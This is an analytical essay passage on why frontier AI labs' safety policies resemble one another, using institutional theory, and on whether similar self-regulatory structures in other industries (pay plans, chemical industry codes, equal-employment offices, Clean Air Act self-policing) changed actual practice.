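The figure for credentials is the largest, but it comes from only seven estimates. In the mimetic figures, organizations were more likely to copy practices that were common or that large and successful organizations used, but hardly any more likely to copy practices that had produced good results for others. This is some evidence against the idea that imitation spreads the best solutions.

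Heugens and Lander describe the support for mimetic pressure as strong because its effect was consistent. The word seems generous for a correlation of 0.09, but the effect was positive almost everywhere. The effect of coercive pressure varied so much between settings that in some, more pressure went with less similarity. Effects were smaller in the United States than elsewhere, and smaller in studies that followed organizations over time than in studies that looked at one moment. More recent studies reported larger effects, and they suggest this could be because results against an established theory had become harder to publish.

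Still, the pressure may be strong in a particular field even if the average correlation is low. If a law makes every organization adopt the same office, neither the pressure nor the outcome varies, so there is no correlation to measure. Tolbert and Zucker found a large effect of state law because they could compare states that had such a law with states that did not. In a small field whose members all face much the same regulators and critics, a statistical test may find very little even if the pressure is overwhelming. The evidence then has to come from how the individual organizations came to adopt the structure.

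### Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling

Diffusion is the spread of a particular practice from one organization to another. It often occurs together with isomorphism, but either can occur alone. Suppose fifty hospitals adopt the idea of a patient advocate. If some appoint a lawyer who reports to the board and others a volunteer with a desk in the lobby, the idea has diffused but the hospitals are hardly more alike. Hospitals in two countries with no contact may also become more alike without any diffusion between them, because the laws of both countries happen to require the same department.

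Organizations with the same structure are not necessarily decoupled, even if they adopted it for appearances. Every hospital in a region may have the same handwashing rule because the same insurer demanded it, and the staff at all of them may still wash their hands. An organization that adopts a rule to gain approval can end up following it, because the people it hires to administer the rule take it seriously or because whoever demanded it sends inspectors.

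Decoupling does not imply isomorphism either. A hospital can ignore its founder's unique code of conduct as thoroughly as it could ignore a standard one. Pressure for legitimacy makes decoupling more likely, but only evidence about practice can show whether it has happened.

### Telling legitimacy-seeking from independent discovery

Several organizations may have the same structure because each independently found that it was a good solution, or because each wanted to look proper. They may also have copied it from one another because it works, not necessarily to win approval. An outsider can't read the managers' minds, but the record should look different under each explanation.

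The timing of adoption is the easiest evidence to obtain. If an organization adopts a structure to solve its own problem, it should do so when the problem appears, so adoption dates should vary with local conditions, as they did among the early reforming cities. An organization that wants approval should adopt when its audience starts to care, for example after a scandal, a new law or a prominent competitor's announcement, whether or not it has the problem yet. But a scandal can also alert everyone to a real danger, so a cluster of adoptions just after one is much better evidence of legitimacy-seeking if it includes organizations that the danger does not affect.

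Matching wording can show copying. Two hospitals might independently decide to isolate infectious patients, but they are unlikely to describe the decision in the same unusual sentence or make the same mistake in a cross-reference. Copied wording is weaker evidence of motive. Lawyers reuse contract clauses because courts have already interpreted them, and a careful manager may borrow a good rule word for word to save time. Two documents may also match because a law prescribes the language.

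Copying is stronger evidence of isomorphism when the organization has no use for the feature it copies. If a hospital without a maternity ward sets up an obstetrics committee, the committee solves no problem there, and a manager who copied only what worked would have left it out. The duplicated services at the public television station are evidence of this kind, and the executives' own doubts strengthen it. But an outsider may miss a use that exists, or the hospital may be planning to open a maternity ward next year. It helps to ask whether anyone inside can say what the feature is for.

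Organizations may also become alike because they share advisers. DiMaggio and Powell noted that a small number of large consulting firms had spread a few organizational models across the United States. If a consultant's clients all have the same structure despite having different problems, while similar organizations with other consultants have a different one, the structure probably came from the consultant. This is strong evidence that the clients didn't discover the structure independently, but it is less clear evidence that they were seeking legitimacy, since a client may hire an adviser for expertise as well as reputation, and the adviser may be right.

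An organization's response when a structure fails can be the most revealing evidence of why it adopted the structure, though this evidence takes the longest to arrive. Managers who adopted a structure because they thought it worked should repair or drop it once they learn that it doesn't, while those who adopted it for approval have reason to keep it for as long as their audience expects it. They may also drop a useful structure when fashions change. Tolbert and Zucker, in their later paper, argue that institutionalization is a matter of degree. A structure that organizations have adopted widely but do not yet take for granted may disappear quickly after a public failure, even if they adopted it for approval. The comparison is also only possible where people can recognize failure. If a structure is meant to prevent rare disasters, a sincere manager would also keep it through years when nothing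 goes wrong.

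## How alike the labs' safety structures are, and why

In its December 2025 comparison, METR checked each of the twelve published frontier safety policies for nine elements.

| Element | Policies that have it | Policies that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | 12 | None |
| Accountability for following the policy | 12 | None |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 | None |
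| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests meant to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Six companies have all nine: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere, a Canadian company that builds language models for businesses, has four. The companies also plan for similar dangers. Eleven policies cover biological or chemical weapons, eleven cover cyberattacks or malware, and six cover AI that speeds up AI research.

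These counts probably make the policies look more alike than they are. METR based its August 2024 list on what the first three policies (Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's) had in common. The list measures how closely later policies resemble those three and doesn't count other ways of handling the same dangers. The three elements that all twelve policies share are also very general. Almost any company's policy on a hazard would name some precautions, make someone accountable and allow for revision. Only eight policies include conditions for halting development, which could cost a lab a great deal.

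METR itself cautions that each policy is distinct. Cohere and NVIDIA give more weight to harms in particular uses of AI, such as unlawful discrimination. xAI and Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programmers, rely more than the others on numerical test scores. The policies also keep changing. In April 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new versions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine labs on safety. Meta's new version covers loss of control over AI, which METR had not listed among the dangers in Meta's earlier version.

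### The same outline, filled in differently

A policy can include an element yet commit the lab to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the same twelve companies' policies on how much they commit to. SaferAI, which rates labs' risk management, produced the study. Its 65 criteria are adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation and fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a policy could score from 0 percent (no mention) to 100 percent (an exemplary provision), and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will".

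| Lab | Elements METR found, out of nine | Overall score from Stelling and colleagues | Their score for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 10% |
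| Naver | 5 | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 7% |

The two measures put the labs in roughly the same order, but the labs' policies are much more alike in their headings than in the text under them. The six labs with all nine elements range from 18 to 34 percent overall, and from 12 to 49 percent on governance, even though METR found some provision for accountability in every policy.

Much of the difference is in the wording. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing development. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, six months later, xAI says only that it may give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of what it publishes.

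Most of the policies also don't make clear who could stop a release. Stelling and colleagues describe final authority as unclear, yet they gave ten of the twelve policies scores of at least 50 percent for explaining how the lab decides whether to go ahead. These findings can both be true if a policy can set out the steps of a decision without settling whose view wins in a disagreement. Only Microsoft's policy clearly makes particular executives responsible for managing risks. At OpenAI and Anthropic, top executives make the final decision, although OpenAI's board can reverse it.

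The scores should be interpreted with caution. The criteria describe what mature industries do, so low scores are not surprising in a young one. Stelling and colleagues read only the policies, so a lab with careful habits and a short document would score badly. They checked whether each provision existed and how detailed it was, but could not judge whether it would work. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's policy, which came third.

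### Offices, and labs with no policy

Board committees are much less common than policies. Stelling and colleagues found a board-level body with clear responsibility for AI risk in only two of the twelve policies, OpenAI's and Naver's. These are the bodies and officers that eight of the labs described in 2025:

| Lab | Inside the company | At board level or outside management |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee of the board |
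| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Board approves policy changes; Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Naver | Future AI Center and a risk management working group | Board or its risk management committee |
| G42 | Frontier AI Governance Board, made up of managers | Little or nothing |
| Microsoft | Chief Responsible AI Officer | Little or nothing |
| Meta | A leadership team | Little or nothing |
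| Google DeepMind | Unnamed governance bodies | Little or nothing |
| xAI | Little or nothing | Little or nothing |

The table shows only what the labs' policies mention, and a company may have a team or committee that its policy leaves out. For example, Google DeepMind's previous policy named three internal councils, and the company may well have kept them after removing their names from the policy.

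Labs can also have a safety policy but little or no safety team, or vice versa. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which has a policy. They gave some credit for dedicated teams to two Chinese labs, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which had no published policy as of June 2026. DeepSeek, also Chinese, and the French lab Mistral had no published policy either.

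Other companies had promised a policy but had not published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an earlier edition of its index, lists 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's document covered on-device AI.

### Pressure from governments

In May 2024, sixteen companies at an international summit in Seoul agreed to publish a policy on severe risks, and four more joined later. Signatories agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already had policies. Nine others published one afterwards, including Meta and xAI, whose first versions came out in February 2025, the month of the follow-up summit in Paris.

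All twelve companies in METR's comparison had signed the Seoul summit's Frontier AI Safety Commitments. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed, and have no published policy. This is some evidence that the summit led labs to publish safety policies, but companies that were already planning a policy would have been more willing to sign. The pressure was also fairly weak, since eight of the twenty signatories had not published a policy by December 2025 and suffered no penalty. Publishing a policy also did not mean that a lab had put it into practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) still lists OpenAI's policy as being implemented.

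Cohere signed the Seoul commitments and published a frontier safety policy. The policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, but not AI that acts autonomously or copies itself, because Cohere considered the research on those dangers too immature. Fear of catastrophe alone would have given Cohere little reason to write such a policy. It may have wanted to keep the promise it made at Seoul, or to reassure its business customers.

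The European Union added legal weight in July 2025 with its Code of Practice. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls "systemic risk". A company can show that it meets these duties by signing the Code and giving the EU's AI Office a policy that satisfies the Code's criteria, which include measurable risk tiers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), the company must also decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether the risks are acceptable, and assign responsibility for those risks at every level of the organization.

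The Code also gives labs a reason to keep up with one another. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), companies accept that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art" unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If regulators judge the state of the art by what leading labs do, a lab that imitates them also complies with the law, and an outsider can't tell whether its motive was imitation or compliance.

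The Future of Life Institute connects the labs' recent revisions to approaching legal deadlines in Europe and the United States, but its own list of policy versions only partly supports this. As of June 2026, OpenAI's policy still dated from April 2025, before the Code existed, and xAI's dated from August 2025.

California's law on safety frameworks, Senate Bill 53, dates from September 2025. Its duty to comply is unusual because each company writes the rules it must follow. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but say it is unclear what would count as a violation. The law gives labs a stronger reason to have a policy than to make it demanding, since a lab can reduce its risk of a fine by being more careful or by promising less. The law doesn't explain all the vague wording, because xAI softened its policy before the law passed.

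Anthropic almost certainly took the figures in its Frontier Compliance Framework from SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework, Anthropic's second safety document, uses nearly the same figures of more than fifty deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic explains there that its first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, uses "catastrophic risk" for something much worse, such as a threat to human existence. Labs that chose their own figures differed widely. xAI's policy refers to more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, far less than the severe harm in OpenAI's. It would therefore be a great coincidence if Anthropic's own analysis had produced figures so close to the law's.

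The broadest demand came on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, and ensures that they do not break into computer systems.
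2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company acts.

The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, and according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it sets no common testing method. It is still a form of coercive pressure, because the labs depend on the federal government. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its release, citing national security. The accord also leaves open that its steps could become law, which gives companies a reason to adopt them early.

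According to the National Law Review, this arrangement of management controls, internal testing, independent testing and board oversight is familiar from many other industries. Most of the labs had not written it into their policies. Among the six signatories, Stelling and colleagues had found a clearly responsible board committee only at OpenAI, and little or no internal audit at any of them. The accord therefore offers a rare chance to observe how pressure affects the labs' structures. NVIDIA mainly sells chips and Anthropic mainly sells access to its own models, so they face rather different dangers. If both soon have the same kind of board committee and audit team, the accord will be a better explanation than their circumstances.

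The Seoul commitments, the EU Code and SB 53 all call for thresholds, which three labs already had in their policies before the Seoul summit ended. Government pressure can therefore explain why later companies adopted this kind of policy, but not why the first ones did.

### Copying among labs

Anthropic published the first policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul commitments. This order is consistent with labs copying a respected competitor, but it also fits the other explanations, since all three were working on the most capable models of the time. The wording of the policies is better evidence of why they are alike.

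One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger is that the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", and one of Meta's four criteria uses the same phrase. Two teams are unlikely to have chosen it independently. Both companies also require the danger to be plausible and "net new". Meta first published a policy in February 2025 and OpenAI published its current version that April, so either could have borrowed from the other, or both from a third source.

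Other matches are weaker. Amazon has "Critical Capability Thresholds", much like Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic and G42 both promise to seek outside advice on their "capability and safeguards assessments". These matches suggest that labs read one another's policies or had the same advisers, but they don't show why the labs adopted similar language.

If labs copied mainly to find the best solutions, they should have borrowed one another's strongest provisions, and they mostly haven't. A lab that took the best provision on each criterion from the twelve policies would score 54 percent by Stelling and colleagues' method, while the median is 18 percent. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined score would be 75 percent and the median is 20 percent. Every provision is public, so a lab could borrow any of them without doing new research, though carrying it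 out may be expensive. This limited borrowing resembles Heugens and Lander's weak result for copying what had worked for others.

Some of the commitments most worth copying come from companies outside the leading labs. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company other than the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leaders in AI capability. Naver, for example, commits to testing its models every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. The researchers suggest that such companies may make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to keep them.

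Competition explains some shared provisions better than a wish for approval does. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies allowed the labs to consider whether rivals had equivalent safeguards, and Google DeepMind added such a clause to its policy in September 2025. Several labs have also weakened their pledges to pause, and some cited competitors. Google DeepMind may have imitated the other two, but all three sell similar products to the same customers, and a lab that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs loses business. DiMaggio and Powell would call this competitive isomorphism, and it would probably occur even if no outsider cared what the policies contained.

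### Shared advisers and staff

Much of the similarity may come from people who advise several labs. METR itself is the source for the claim that it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy, but the timing makes the claim plausible. METR reports evaluating early OpenAI and Anthropic models in partnership with the companies in March 2023, six months before the first policy appeared.

METR's later work has made the form easier to reproduce. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a public-domain model policy for an imaginary lab, with sample language and blanks to fill in. It draws mainly on the EU Code, and also on METR's comparison of existing policies. A new lab that uses it will therefore reproduce features of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, perhaps without reading any of them. METR says the draft does not necessarily represent its view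 of an ideal policy, but a busy drafter may treat it as one.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, also helped define what a policy should contain. It published a brief on the components of safety frameworks in November 2024, between the Seoul summit and the policies of early 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft mention the Forum in their policies as a place to share information about risks. DiMaggio and Powell expected managers' activity in trade associations to make organizations more alike. The Forum may be an example of this, and SaferAI's help with G42's policy may be a smaller one.

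Employees may also carry ideas between labs. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling highly capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024. Because of such moves, the labs' safety staff probably share assumptions about which dangers matter and what a good test looks like. The moves are weak evidence that policies spread the same way, because nobody has shown that a particular employee brought a particular rule from one lab to another.

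### The same problem, the same answer

The labs' safety structures may also be alike because the labs face the same problem and it has an obvious answer. A lab doesn't know exactly what a new model can do until it has built it, so it has to test. A test is of little use unless the lab has decided beforehand which results would be alarming, so it needs thresholds. Once a model crosses a threshold, the lab can add safeguards, hold the model back or accept the risk. A competent team could easily work this out without having heard of METR. Other industries also commonly use rules that require stronger controls when an indicator of risk passes a set level.

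The early record fits this explanation well. Three of the labs with the most capable models published the first three policies before the Seoul commitments existed, much like the cities that reformed early in Tolbert and Zucker's study. The labs' choice of which dangers to cover is also reasonable. In its comparison, METR cites OpenAI's finding that one of its systems, before safeguards were added, was close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. A lab with that result would have good reason to include biology in its policy whatever its competitors did.

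Some of the differences also suggest that companies were thinking about their own products, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have copied Anthropic's list. Magic planned to sell AI for writing software. Its policy covers cyberattack, automated AI research and AI that copies itself, and includes biological weapons only as a potential concern. It also commits Magic to developing detailed tests before releasing its most advanced coding models.

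The technical problem is a weaker explanation for the companies that came later. The ones with policies are those that publicly promised to have one. Naver and Cohere have published policies, but DeepSeek and Alibaba have not, even though they build more capable models and so should need them more. The Chinese labs also answer to a different government, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute. They may have internal rules that they don't publish. But an audience of Western governments and critics would explain why other labs publish theirs, and the technical problem alone would not.

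The policies' omissions are harder to interpret. No policy scored above 10 percent for a process to discover kinds of risk not yet listed, and none states what probability of severe harm the lab would find unacceptable. The labs may have copied one another's omissions, or nobody may know how to do these things for AI. The second explanation is less convincing for the missing search for new risks, because OpenAI promised a dedicated effort to find them in its first policy, in 2023. It also doesn't apply to the missing risk officers and audit teams, which banks and nuclear operators have long had. Cost or inconvenience could explain those gaps without any copying.

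On balance, the evidence suggests that the first labs were mostly trying to solve a real problem and that government pressure did much to spread their solution. The evidence is somewhat stronger on timing than on motive, and with only twelve companies, two or three unusual cases could change this conclusion. Imitation and professional influence are particularly hard to separate, because a lab that consults METR's comparison to find out what a policy should contain is both imitating other labs and taking a specialist's advice. Early drafts and internal messages might show which mattered more, but labs seldom release them.

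## What adopted structures changed in other industries

AI labs rarely let outsiders compare their safety policies with their decisions. Researchers have made that comparison in a few other industries, mostly because American law required companies to report some of their practices as well as the structures they had adopted. Some of the structures researchers studied changed practice substantially, while others had no detectable effect.

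### Executive pay plans and share buybacks

In the 1980s, large investors in American companies complained that chief executives were not accountable to shareholders. One popular remedy was the long-term incentive plan, which pays executives extra only if the company meets performance goals over three to six years. A board adopts the plan and announces it to shareholders, but the plan doesn't affect pay until the board makes grants under it.

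*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) covers 570 large corporations over two decades. Companies were especially likely to adopt a long-term incentive plan and leave it unused if they had a powerful chief executive or had been performing badly. Early adopters were more likely to use their plans than late adopters. Tolbert and Zucker had inferred that early and late adopters among American cities had different motives, but they had data only on adoption, while Westphal and Zajac also had data on whether companies used their plans.

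In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) examined 197 plans from a sample of more than 400 corporations. Companies made no grants under 102 of the plans (52 percent). Delay doesn't explain this, because every company that used its plan made its first grants upon adopting it. Where companies did make grants, these averaged 26 percent of total compensation.

They also measured how much each company's share price rose, compared with companies of similar risk, in the two days up to the mailing of the announcement. Only some companies had explained the plan as a way to align executives' interests with shareholders'.

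| | Company gave this explanation | Company did not |
|---|---|---|
| Plan used | 2.15% | 1.44% |
| Plan never used | 2.83% | 1.37% |

Investors rewarded the unused plans about as much as the used ones, and the wording of the announcement affected their reaction more than whether the company made any grants. The gains in share price were still there about a year later. Big institutional investors seem to have been no harder to satisfy, since prices rose whether they held many of a company's shares or few. Companies typically announced their first grants in the same document as the plan, so investors who read it could have noticed when no grants were included. Many probably assumed that the grants would come later.

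An unused plan also seems to have protected executives from other reforms. Investors often wanted companies to stop letting the chief executive chair the board. In the three years after adopting an unused plan, a company's odds of separating the two jobs were less than half those of a company with no plan. The plan might not explain this difference, because companies whose chief executives dominated the board might have been more likely both to leave plans unused and to keep the jobs together. The researchers could control for that dominance only as far as they could measure it. If the effect is real, it is worrying for labs, because a safety committee that does very little could still reduce outside pressure for a more active one.

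*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) examines share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to shareholders by buying some of its own shares. It covers 412 large American companies from 1985 to 1991. These companies adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. A plan states how many shares the company may buy but not exactly when. In an average year with a plan in force, companies bought only 9 percent of the shares available under it.

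Companies that announced stock buybacks bought back less when the chief executive had more power over the board. The researchers measured this power by combining four signs: long service compared with the directors', a board that had mostly joined after the chief executive, a chief executive who also chaired the board, and directors who owned little stock. Companies also bought back less if their directors sat on the boards of other companies that had left buybacks unfinished. They did the same if those other companies had left incentive plans unused, which suggests that executives learned from their peers that they could adopt a policy without carrying it out. Decoupling may therefore spread through a field much as policies do.

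The chief executive's power had a small measured effect, though Westphal and Zajac describe it as a strong predictor. An increase of about one standard deviation in that power was associated with a drop of 0.4 percentage points in annual purchases, from an average of 9. Directors' ties to other companies had a larger effect. A company tied only to others that had bought none of their planned shares bought about 2 points less a year than one tied only to companies that had bought all of them. An unfinished buyback is also more ambiguous than an unused pay plan, since a company may have a good reason to wait, such as a high share price.

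### The chemical industry's Responsible Care program

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans' trust in the whole chemical industry suffered, and the share with a favorable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that when an industry fails to regulate itself, all its firms often suffer the consequences. Each firm is then tempted to leave the effort to the others. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's leading US trade group, tried to solve this problem in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

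Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices among them. The codes required firms to carry out certain functions and employ certain specialists, but they set no targets for results. For example, a firm had to keep reducing its waste, but it could decide how much and which kind, so a program to save office paper might have been enough. Each firm assessed its own progress in a report signed by its chief executive, and the codes did not require outsiders to check these reports. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

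*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical firms. The data covered about 1,500 firms and 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, including 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996. American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions to the government each year. King and Lenox weighted the reported emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

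The firms that joined tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, so the industry's bad reputation could hurt them most. They also polluted more than comparable firms. King and Lenox had expected this, because membership gives a poor performer some protection. After an accident, the firm can show that it followed accepted practice, and when many firms display the same program, outsiders have trouble telling which ones are careful.

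Membership did not lead to faster improvement. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement was about 11 percentage points higher than before, while members' was only about 2 points higher. This difference remained when the researchers compared each firm with its own earlier record. They also compared firms' emissions with those of their peers, using only the years after 1990. Members again did worse, but the result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. That version of the test relied on firms that joined or left after 1990, and few did.

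The study is therefore better evidence that Responsible Care didn't help its members improve than that it made them worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more completely than other firms did, which would have made them appear more polluting at the start. King and Lenox suggest that the program may even have done some good outside its membership by drawing critics' attention to firms that had not joined.

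The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Someone who looked only at the members would have seen their pollution fall after they adopted the program and might well have credited the program. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

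Emissions data cannot show which kind of decoupling occurred. Some members may have ignored the codes, and others may have followed them faithfully through measures such as saving office paper. Neither response would necessarily have made their toxic emissions fall any faster.

King and Lenox contrast the program with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspected its members' plants. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in detail, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", backed the institute. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a member, and the commission then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical firms, and they competed less with one another. King and Lenox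 conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the firms and know enough to judge them.

The chemical industry later moved partly in this direction. By 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification.

### Equal-employment offices and the courts

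The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited American employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But it did not clearly define discrimination, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist Lauren Edelman used a survey of 346 organizations to study when they created offices and written rules against discrimination. She argued that employers responded to the vague law with visible signs of compliance, which came to define what the law required as they became standard.

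Edelman's survey data cover the adoption of structures, so they cannot show how many of the offices changed anyone's chances of being hired. An earlier case study by Edelman and colleagues, which Westphal and Zajac summarize, provides evidence on practice. In it, an affirmative action officer at a small liberal arts college issued the policy statements the law called for but preserved discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

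Such structures can affect the law as well as the employer. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and four colleagues analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to treat a grievance procedure or an anti-discrimination policy as evidence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it worked. This was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, or when the case depended on facts about the organization that judges could not observe. Edelman develops the argument in *Working Law* (2016), which includes a chapter on courts' deference to symbolic compliance.

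This difficulty would be greater for a judge in a case against a lab. Few judges could tell whether a test for bioweapons risk was adequate, but any judge could see that a lab has a policy, a safety team and a board committee. If courts began to accept these structures as proof of reasonable care, labs would have a strong reason to keep them but less reason to make them work.

### Who became a manager

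Some equal-employment structures did change practice. For *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly asked 708 private workplaces which of seven diversity programs they had adopted and when. They matched the answers with the workplaces' federal filings from 1971 to 2002, which gave the race and sex of managers, to compare the make-up of management before and after each program.

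Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff, which made someone responsible for results, had the broadest effects. After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man rose by roughly 10 to 30 percent, depending on the group. The change in numbers was smaller than this may sound, because few managers came from these groups to begin with. Mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. Diversity training, and evaluations that graded managers on diversity, had the least effect.

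Training, evaluations, mentoring and networking all worked better in workplaces that had made someone responsible for diversity. Some programs had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, and these employers typically assigned compliance to a particular manager. A plausible reason is that a person with this job notices when a department hires nobody from the mentoring program and asks why. However, Kalev and colleagues could not randomly assign committees to workplaces, and an employer that appoints one may already have decided to promote different people.

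These results make it hard to dismiss committees as purely symbolic. A diversity committee and a diversity training course both look good in an annual report, but the committee was less symbolic than an outsider might have assumed.

### Promises to obey the law

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The federal Environmental Protection Agency offered lower penalties to companies that looked for, reported and fixed their own violations. A facility that joined this program was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel examined which facilities went on to comply better with the law.

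Facilities were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of penalties. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to change, were also less likely to follow through.

The finding about threats is compatible with King and Lenox's view that Responsible Care failed partly because it had no penalties, since the two studies considered different things. Nuclear operators knew that a regulator could act against any of them at any time, whereas the threats in Short and Toffel's study came before the promise, and some of the facilities that gave in to them probably wanted mainly to be left alone. If so, regulators would do well to inspect everyone regularly and be somewhat skeptical of promises extracted under pressure. Some of that skepticism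 may also apply to the White House accord, which labs signed under federal pressure.

### When a school began to enforce its rules

An organization can also start to enforce a rule that it has long ignored, which sociologists call recoupling. Tim Hallett observed this over two years at an urban elementary school and described it in *The Myth Incarnate* (2010). The school had officially adopted accountability, as nearly every American school had by then, but its teachers had been running their classrooms much as they liked. A new principal began to enforce accountability by visiting classrooms to check what teachers were doing and expecting them to follow common standards.

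The teachers called what followed "turmoil". Experienced teachers had used their own routines to judge whether they were doing a good job, and under closer supervision they were no longer sure. They came to see the years before the principal arrived as a time of order, and they organized against her.

The study covers one school and has no comparison group, so it cannot show how often enforcement has this effect or whether the pupils learned more. It suggests that decoupling can be comfortable for people inside an organization, who may have built careers around the gap between formal rules and practice. If a lab began to apply a testing rule that its engineers had learned to work around, they would probably complain, and some might resign, even if the rule were a good one. Conflict over safety at a lab could therefore mean that executives are ignoring a rule, which is the more obvious explanation,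 or that they have started to enforce one.

### What the effective structures had in common

A structure can fail even when someone is responsible for it, as Responsible Care did although it required firms to employ specialists. Publishing the facts is not enough either. Anyone could look up a chemical firm's emissions, and companies told their shareholders what grants they had made, but this information changed little because nobody who read it had both a reason to object and the power to do much about it.

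The structures with better records met several conditions that Responsible Care did not. Employers with diversity staff had made a specific person responsible for a result they could count, the make-up of their management. Many of these employers also answered to a federal agency. At nuclear plants, inspectors who understood the work could pass their findings to a regulator with the power to close the plant. Facilities that kept their promises under the Clean Air Act tended to have regulators who watched them closely. The evidence for each condition is fairly thin and comes mainly from one or two studies, but the failures are easier to explain if several conditions have to hold at once.

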